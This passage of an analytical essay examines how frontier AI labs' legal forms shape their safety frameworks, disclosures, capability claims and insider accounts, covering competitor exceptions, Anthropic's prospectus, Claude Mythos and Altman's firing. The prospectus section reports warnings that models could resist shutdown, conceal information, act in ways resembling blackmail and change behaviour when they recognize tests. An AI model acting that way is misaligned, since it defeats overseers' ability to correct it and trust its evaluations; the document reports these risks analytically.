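OpenAI added its current exception in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It set three conditions:

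- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change;
- its safeguards must stay "more protective than the other AI developer," and it must share information to support that claim.

Two of these conditions require disclosure, so OpenAI would violate the framework if it relaxed its safeguards in secret. But it can redact what it publishes about tests and safeguards to protect its intellectual property.

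Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk," but that limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the two policies differ less than they appear to. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by citing stronger safeguards, not a rival's conduct.

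Google DeepMind had introduced a broader exception two months before OpenAI, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. It recommended these safeguards to all developers and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on what others did.

These exceptions are in documents that the labs wrote voluntarily. OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It contains no exception for competitors. In it, OpenAI commits not to release a model with unacceptable remaining risk until it has added further safeguards, and to publish details of its risk assessments when a model launches. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. SB 53 penalizes a developer for violating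 its own framework, so splitting the documents probably means the law doesn't cover the more ambitious promises in the voluntary ones.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic was the first lab to publish a safety framework, in September 2023, and for more than two years it appeared to make the strictest promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

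*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the promise always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic added a footnote that let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then make the case for regulation to the US government.

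On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the language that implied it would pause. It moved its most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

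Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The table lists Anthropic's promises in different competitive situations. The policy contains no promise for the situation in the last row.

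| Anthropic's position | Competitors' safeguards | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Any | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| One of several labs with highly capable models | Strong at every competitor | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Any | One competitor has a much better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
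| One of several labs with highly capable models | Weak at one or more competitors | None |

The situation in the last row matters most in the racing model, where a close rival pushes the leader to cut precautions. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover. It argues that if a careful lab stopped alone, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research.

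The revision weakened the promise, but it may have made Anthropic more candid. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to add very costly safeguards or pause if it concluded that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund note that this gave it a reason not to reach that conclusion. Anthropic can now describe a risk as high without having to stop work.

Anthropic has also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike most system cards, these reports give an overall judgment of the risk and cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic may redact the reports to protect trade secrets, but it must disclose every redaction. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must show each section, almost unredacted, to at least one outside reviewer and ask for a public assessment.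 It may divide the sections among several reviewers. Reviewers may criticise Anthropic freely but may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size, cost or architecture.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research institute GovAI, at first disliked the revision but came to see it more favorably. They thought it better to admit a constraint than to retain a promise the company would not keep. They still have serious worries, however. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and other companies may copy the weaker promise without copying the reports. A pause would also have been a costly signal that the danger was real, while a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model would attract much less attention.

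That last objection seems to me the strongest of the three only if labs would really have paused.

Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. Labs have also slowed down without such a promise. OpenAI did so with Astra, and Anthropic delayed training its next flagship model.

### Scores for the frameworks

Outside assessors give all the frameworks low marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. Any of the companies could raise its score to 54% by matching the best of the 12 on every criterion.

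Many of the gaps concerned who makes decisions and who checks them. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. They also found that some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

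Anthropic's first place is weak evidence that unusual governance produces stricter promises. The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision. That revision removed the implied promise to pause but added Risk Reports and outside review, so a new score could be higher or lower.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software in US courts to the labs' voluntary commitments. It rates the voluntary commitments weakest in design, though the ratings are one person's judgment. Rost also argues that disclosure works best against ordinary trade secrecy and less well when a model can recognize a test and change its behaviour. A lab could then publish an honest system card on time and still be wrong about the model.

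### Public-benefit duties and stricter promises

Anthropic for a time made a stricter promise than Google DeepMind, but it moved toward Google DeepMind's position under competitive pressure. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, six months before it became a public benefit corporation. All three labs have now made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

A duty to the public does not settle whether a lab should keep such a promise. Anthropic defended its revision as better for society. A director could in good conscience support it for that reason or mainly to keep up with OpenAI, since the balancing duty permits both.

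Governance has had a clearer effect on procedure. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers. This gives them some influence over disclosure, although the review may be private. But the Trust did not prevent the February revision, even though Anthropic's rules required the board to consult it. At OpenAI, material changes to the legal compliance framework go to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

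### The cryptography statement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, rival PBCs whose chief executives are also rivals, issued a joint statement that disclosed a discovery but withheld most of its details (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, each lab had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." They named no algorithm, and they are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

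Withholding the methods benefits the public because anyone who knew how the attacks worked could use them against systems that still rely on the weak cryptography, which takes time to replace. Even naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer standards, which do not share the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027. The general warning gives other organisations a reason to do the same without giving attackers instructions.

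Anthropic had acted differently in July, when publication was less dangerous. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic had the same legal form and the same main rival in both months, so the likely harm from publication best explains the difference.

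The worked example gives the same answer. Suppose publishing an attack has a proprietary cost of 10, but the lab's leaders value the public harm at 50, so that b = −50. A lab with an ordinary profit motive would publish only if its model were worth more than 120, and a lab with half that motive only if its model were worth more than 220. No model is worth more than 100, so neither lab publishes, and outsiders can't infer a lab's legal form from its silence when the expected harm is this large.

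The secrecy also has drawbacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that the labs and the government coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. The National Security Agency had called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, but a statement it issued with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that bitcoin owners still cannot tell whether the mathematics behind its signatures is affected. It also objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two labs and the officials they consult.

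Withholding the dates is harder to justify than withholding the methods. The labs say they reported the weaknesses "promptly," but without dates nobody outside the labs and the government can check this. There may be a security reason, since dates could help an adversary work out which models made the discoveries. Competitors could also use the dates to work out how far each lab had got.

The government's part in the decision to withhold details makes it difficult to attribute that decision to the labs' public-benefit duties. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a report that the National Security Agency had asked both labs to suspend their cryptography research, which they appear to be continuing. An ordinary company under the same pressure might well have withheld the same details. The joint announcement fits the theory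 of cooperation between labs, because neither had to stay quiet while the other took the credit.

A transparency index that counts public facts would score Anthropic's July post higher than the December statement, although Anthropic may have followed the same policy both times. It would also miss what the labs told the government. A fairer index would record whether a lab admits that it is withholding something, gives a reason, and lets an independent expert check that reason. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI admitted that they were withholding something, but they gave no explicit reason for withholding their methods and dates and named no outside cryptographer who had examined the findings.

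## How labs describe capabilities and what their systems are

A lab can mislead through emphasis even when it publishes many facts about its systems, and a lab that publishes few can still describe them fairly. Researchers have studied how labs frame their systems by counting words in the labs' publications and by closely reading their leaders' essays. None of these studies compares labs by legal form, though readers can group some of the results by it.

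### Studies of the labs' language

The largest of these studies, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), covers only OpenAI. It includes 454 documents that the company published between December 2015 and July 2025, of which 424 were website articles and 30 were research publications. The researchers tracked 75 concepts by computer, counting variants such as "safe" and "safety" together, and then read the documents that mentioned ethics.

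Only 16 of the articles on OpenAI's website (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word. The article that used these words most announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included one of them. The table gives the number of mentions on the website in selected years.

| Concept | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 30 | 121 | 27 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
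| Risk | 11 | 19 | 9 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Benefiting humanity | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

OpenAI's mentions of safety quadrupled in 2019, the year it became a capped-profit company, but fell back the next year. The lasting rise began in 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, though its legal form had not changed since 2019. These are raw counts, so part of the rise may be due to OpenAI writing more. The counts also combine different meanings of a word. "Policy" peaked in 2017 with 143 mentions, probably because researchers who train AI by trial and error call a system's rule for choosing actions its policy.

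*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that two AI executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, published within weeks of each other in late 2024. Altman's is about 1,000 words long and Amodei's about 10,000, but Barkett found the same four rhetorical moves in both. Each author denies being a prophet while predicting the future, presents powerful AI as the next stage of history, concedes some risks within an optimistic story, and makes AI companies seem indispensable without describing them as businesses.

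Barkett attributes the resemblance to the position the two firms share, since competitors have good reasons to sound different. That is plausible, but both labs had unusual governance at the time. Without a similar essay from the head of an ordinary company, it is impossible to tell whether only mission-driven labs talk this way or any lab would when it needs billions of dollars.

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied a wider sample of 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He coded sentences for excessive trust in technology and for the opposite, then subtracted one from the other. The executives varied widely, and some changed their stance over time. After ChatGPT appeared, their texts became more polarized and, on the whole, expressed more trust in technology. Many mentioned a risk mainly to introduce a proposal for more technology.

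The closest thing to a comparison by legal form is a November summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025) of what eight labs and their leaders say about extreme risks such as human extinction. The table gives legal forms as of November 2025.

| Lab | Legal form | The company's statements | Its leaders' statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust above it | Regular warnings | Regular warnings |
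| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | Occasional warnings | Altman's warnings have softened |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | Rare | DeepMind's leaders warn regularly; Google's do not |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Rare | Mostly dismissive |
| xAI | Ordinary company | None | Musk has warned since 2014 |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | Few | The chief executive rarely speaks; a researcher has warned about jobs |
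| Z.ai | Ordinary company | None | The chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence |
| Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary company | Rare | Rare |

The two labs with unusual forms come first for official statements, but the pattern does not hold for individual leaders. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as Altman and Amodei. Altman talked about "lights out for all of us" in 2023, but in 2025, when OpenAI was still a capped-profit company, he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable".

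The founders of DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, warn in interviews about the dangers of AI, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the biggest risk could be missing out. A subsidiary's leaders can hold strong views about danger without being able to make them the parent company's position.

A lab's wording may also change what readers believe. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested one much-criticized habit, describing AI in human terms. They gave each of 815 Americans one of five packets of articles and surveyed them before and after reading. Two packets covered language models and two covered recommendation systems. For each topic, one packet used human terms (nobody understands how models "think") and the other avoided them. The fifth packet collected warnings about catastrophe.

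The warnings substantially shifted readers' views on responsibility, loss of control, jobs and safety testing, while the human terms made little or no difference. One reading session cannot rule out a slow effect from years of exposure to human terms, but the result suggests that labs' claims about power and danger deserve the most attention.

### The AGI clause

For several years, calling a system AGI would have had commercial consequences for OpenAI. Under its earlier deal with Microsoft, its largest investor, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, roughly AI that does most paid work better than people. The nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI.

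If OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, OpenAI could withhold its most valuable systems from Microsoft and license them to others or to nobody. Otherwise, Microsoft kept its access. This gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early and Microsoft an incentive to dispute the declaration. But OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power, and an early declaration could have ended that support or led to a lawsuit. The AGI clause was therefore probably more useful to OpenAI as a threat in negotiations than it would have been if invoked.

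OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have recognized that their definition of AGI was too loose. In December 2024, The Information reported that they had agreed on a financial definition in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This tied the definition to the profit caps in OpenAI's legal structure and made it a poor description of what a system can do. A system that did most human jobs would not qualify if competition kept its price low, while a less capable but very lucrative product might.

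In October 2025, on the day OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains that Microsoft secured rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came sooner, so less now depended on a declaration. A verified declaration would still have ended OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft.

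OpenAI and Microsoft removed the clause in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032 however far the technology advances, but other companies can now obtain one. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to an overall cap, and may sell through any cloud provider. Exame adds that the new deal drops the expert panel and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce whether it has reached AGI.

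This is the clearest case in which a lab's governance directly affected how it could describe a capability, because OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide whether to call a system AGI. The board never did, but Altman spoke freely about AGI in the meantime. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and in August, during the talks with Microsoft, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term."

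An announcement by OpenAI that it had built AGI would be weaker evidence now than under the 2025 terms, when outside experts would have checked the claim and Microsoft would have had a financial stake in the result. The claim now resembles that of Grossman's doctor who says he is the best in the world. Investors might still reward an AGI announcement, and no contract penalizes OpenAI for making one too soon.

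### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus allows a different comparison, between what a lab tells investors and what its leaders tell everyone else.

The first reason to call Anthropic's risk disclosure frank is its length. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, counted about 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body of the September draft (31%), against 48 pages describing the business. SpaceX, under the same securities rules, used about 38 of 277 pages for risks (14%). Page counts are a crude measure, and SpaceX is mainly a rocket and satellite company, but the gap is large.

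Anthropic wrote that its models could resist shutdown, conceal information and behave in ways "resembling blackmail." It also acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to judge whether they are safe. Wang and Soni found that few, if any, companies had ever warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction. The New Republic highlighted Anthropic's less dramatic admission that nobody yet fully understands how regular use affects mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour.

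Most companies write much blander warnings than Anthropic does. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyzed over 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 US-listed companies. The share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the passages were generic or gave little detail on what the company was doing about the risk. Fear of lawsuits encourages every company to list risks, so it cannot by itself explain why Anthropic's warnings go so much further.

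The case that Anthropic played down danger rests on its leaders' other statements. thezvi complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats controlling AI as a routine technical matter. The contrast with the leaders' statements is sharpest on self-improving AI. In December 2025, Jared Kaplan warned that human control might begin to erode once an AI system starts training its own successor, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI could design its own successor by 2030*. He thought this could happen between 2027 and 2030. In a June 2026 essay on the same trend, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and they urged an industry-wide pause, Fortune (2026) reported.

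The prospectus makes self-improvement sound more like a quality-control problem. Models might pass their successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate," and new models might arrive too fast for Anthropic to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These dangers are real but milder than the loss of control Kaplan described. Elsewhere, the prospectus presents self-improvement as an advantage over rivals.

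The same softening affects statements about probability. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. The prospectus says advanced AI "could pose" existential risks, which fits a chance of one in ten or one in a million. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025, for *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, that he wanted to speak more forcefully as AI grew more powerful, but the prospectus did not do so.

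The two readings are compatible because Anthropic's prospectus is remarkably candid compared with other companies' filings but restrained compared with its own leaders' essays, especially about the idea at the centre of its business plan. Someone who read only the prospectus would learn that Anthropic considers catastrophe possible but not how seriously some of its staff take that possibility.

The draft also left out how much Anthropic spends on safety research. A few weeks earlier, the company had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Investors could have learned more about Anthropic's priorities from an annual figure than from another page of warnings.

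Anthropic's legal form affects the wording of its disclosures to investors. The phrase "Company Purpose," always capitalized, appears 42 times, by the L.A. Times' count. An ordinary company would have no public benefit in its charter to refer to. However, Anthropic also tells investors that it cannot assure them it will achieve this purpose, and that frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier." Being a public benefit corporation gave Anthropic terms for discussing the public interest, but its charter did not settle how strongly to word its warnings.

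### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

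Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The examples in Financial Express' *Claude Mythos overhyped?* include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for 16 years and through five million automated tests.

Skeptics called it hype. The scientist Gary Marcus relayed the security expert Heidy Khlaaf's objections that Anthropic had given no independent comparison with other tools, that outsiders could not evaluate the model, and that it was unclear how much people had helped the model. Altman called Anthropic's message "fear-based marketing" (Axios, *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, 2026). That month, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric (Angelo,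 2026).

The restriction could have been both a precaution and an advertisement. It could also have been due to a shortage of computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish precaution from advertising.

| Evidence | If mainly a precaution | If mainly an advertisement | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by outsiders | They confirm the abilities without much human help | The abilities shrink outside Anthropic's own conditions | Critics said in April that outsiders could not evaluate the model |
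| Rivals' models | Mythos is clearly better at exploiting flaws | Models already on sale do about as well | Disputed |
| Timing of wider access | It follows new safeguards or completed repairs | It follows publicity or fundraising | A safeguarded version came out after two months |
| Lost sales | Anthropic turns away customers it could have served | Little is lost and demand builds up | Not public |
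| Internal discussion | Mostly about misuse | Mostly about publicity | Not public |

The digital-rights group EFF argues that Mythos was not uniquely dangerous and that, even if it was modestly better, other developers were closing the gap. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought that models anyone could download might match its abilities within months and lead to widespread ransomware, which would make even a short head start valuable to defenders. A rival's catching up soon afterwards is therefore weak evidence that restricting Mythos was a stunt.

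The later releases are slight evidence that Anthropic restricted Mythos out of precaution rather than for publicity. According to Barlow (2026), in *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’*, in June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos with extensive safety controls added. It kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved users. A company interested only in publicity would have had less reason to keep restricting Mythos once it had a public product to sell. But the arrangement also suits a company that wants to charge different customers for different versions, and early users called it a preview of AI inequality.

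Alarming language had a commercial cost. In June the White House used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's newest model, which could hurt the whole industry's finances, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and restored them in early July with reworked safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times. EFF thinks Anthropic contributed to the anxiety behind the controls. This is weak evidence of the company's motives in April, since it may not have foreseen the government's reaction, but it makes fear a riskier sales technique for any lab considering it now.

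Legal form explains little of this. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it faced the same suspicion of hype over its staged release of GPT-2. Seven months after Altman's remark about marketing, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers because of similar dangers.

### Google and self-improving AI

Google, an ordinary company, described its progress in two ways within about six weeks. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up the lab's research, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

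In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He used the term in a weak sense, to mean AI helping to build its successors rather than building them without people.

Both statements could be true if research is getting harder. Suppose DeepMind's index still rises by 10 points a year, but would now rise by only 7 without AI's help. AI then accounts for 3 of the 10 points, which is a major contribution, but the index rises no faster than before.

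The explanation for Argon is harder to reconcile with the interview, because DeepMind didn't mention AI when explaining its best recent result, even though it should have if AI was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Kavukcuoglu may have had later work in mind, or the two statements may have served different purposes. A report of steady progress calms people who fear runaway AI, while an interview about faster releases reassures customers and investors that Google is keeping up.

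Anthropic's prospectus differed in a similar way from its warnings about self-improvement. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, and Google, an ordinary company, both stressed the benefits of self-improvement when discussing their competitive position. To find out whether Google's account really changed, outsiders would need the October measurements repeated on newer models with the same definitions.

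### Consciousness and welfare

Labs also say different things about whether their systems might have experiences and whether the systems' welfare matters. There is no accepted test for machine consciousness, so these statements almost entirely reflect how each lab chooses to present its systems.

Anthropic treats the moral status of its models as an open question. It announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, and in August it gave two Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have interests of their own. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it calls the model's moral status deeply uncertain. According to the Hindustan Times, its prospectus for investors also lists sentience among the risks.

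OpenAI also leaves open whether its models are conscious, but it focuses on how users perceive them. In a June 2025 essay, Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, distinguished between whether a model is conscious and whether it seems conscious to the people who talk to it. She thought science could not yet answer the first question and that OpenAI should concentrate on the second. Under OpenAI's guidelines, its models were supposed to acknowledge the uncertainty, but Jang admitted that they often just answered "no."

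In 2022 Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said publicly that its LaMDA model was sentient, and called his claims "wholly unfounded." But two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind helped write a study of how language models trade off points in a game against pain and pleasure described in the text. They regarded the method as a step toward tests for sentience, though they did not claim that the models felt anything.

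Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has taken the firmest position on AI consciousness. In an August 2025 essay, he argued that companies should build AI for people and avoid making it look like a person. He called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous," because people who believed AI was conscious might campaign for its rights. That November, he told CNBC that only biological beings could be conscious.

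Leadership explains these differences better than legal form does. Google and Microsoft are both ordinary listed companies, but Google DeepMind's researchers study a question that Microsoft's Suleyman wants developers to drop. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when OpenAI became one in October 2025, but only Anthropic has made AI welfare a prominent part of its public identity. OpenAI also held its position before it converted.

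Commercial interests could explain some of the same statements. A company that sells software to businesses has good reason to call it a tool, because it might one day have legal duties if its product had interests. A lab that publicly asks whether its model can suffer makes the model sound advanced, but also invites demands that would be expensive to meet.

Suleyman's career could help test these explanations. Before joining Microsoft in 2024, he ran Inflection AI, a PBC that made a friendly chatbot called Pi. If he held the same view of machine consciousness there, it is probably his own and not a result of Microsoft's legal form or interests.

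## Testimony from insiders and courts

Labs choose what goes into their essays, system cards and prospectuses. Directors, employees and court witnesses have sometimes described what the labs left out and what executives did not tell their own boards. Some testified under oath and some had documents, but others were anonymous, and several now run competing companies. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI.

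### The firing of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman as chief executive. The directors wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it hard for them to do their job. They gave no examples.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, said in a podcast interview the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She repeated this under oath in 2026, according to the Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

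In OpenAI's defence, ChatGPT did not look like a major launch beforehand. Staff reportedly saw it as a modest research preview, and developers had been able to use the underlying model for months.

That defence does not cover two omissions about safety reviews. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman also did not mention that Microsoft had tried out the model in India without the committee's approval. An employee pulled the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and told her about the India trial, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*.

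McCauley later testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reported. The directors could fire Altman because the nonprofit legally controlled the company, but they relied on him and his managers to learn what was happening there.

The board's case against Altman came largely from two executives. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear." Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. He said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

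### The quarrel over "Decoding Intentions"

A month before the firing, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Toner and two co-authors on how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. CSET's summary defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender suffers a loss if it does not follow through. For example, a lab might stake its reputation on a public promise or agree to outside checks that will cost it money for years.

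The paper criticised the hype around ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot, Claude, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Altman complained in an email that Toner had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote, according to a New York Times report cited by Futurism.

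Toner says that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. She also says the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him, so she thinks the press exaggerated the paper's importance. Sutskever, who voted with Toner in November, also objected to the paper. He testified that publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her.

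Toner's position had given her unusual freedom to publish. She worked for a university, so she did not need OpenAI's permission, and as a director of the nonprofit she had a duty to its mission, which candid research might serve. Her position also exposed her to the accusation that she was helping a competitor.

### The staff revolt and the review

Lessin recalls in *So Where's That New OpenAI Board?* that most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit after Altman's firing. Altman returned within five days, on terms that included a new board and an independent review.

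The employees' threat is poor evidence that they thought Altman had been candid. According to SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, signed the letter calling for his return because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever signed it to keep the company from falling apart. The directors had fired Altman for not telling the board enough, but employees had almost no information with which to judge that accusation. The directors lost the argument partly because they had told the staff so little.

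The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

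WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's announcement accurately described its decision to fire Altman and its reasons, though this does not establish that the directors were right about him.

OpenAI has never released a full report of the findings about its own chief executive, Sam Altman, so outsiders have only the summary it published. According to New Yorker extracts quoted in thezvi, directors received the findings in an oral briefing. Altman told the magazine he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received this briefing, but a person with direct knowledge called that a lie.

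### Agreements that silenced former employees

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it, according to her account in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. An extract that mhlakhani (2024) posted quotes the separation letter, which gave employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units, OpenAI's version of shares.

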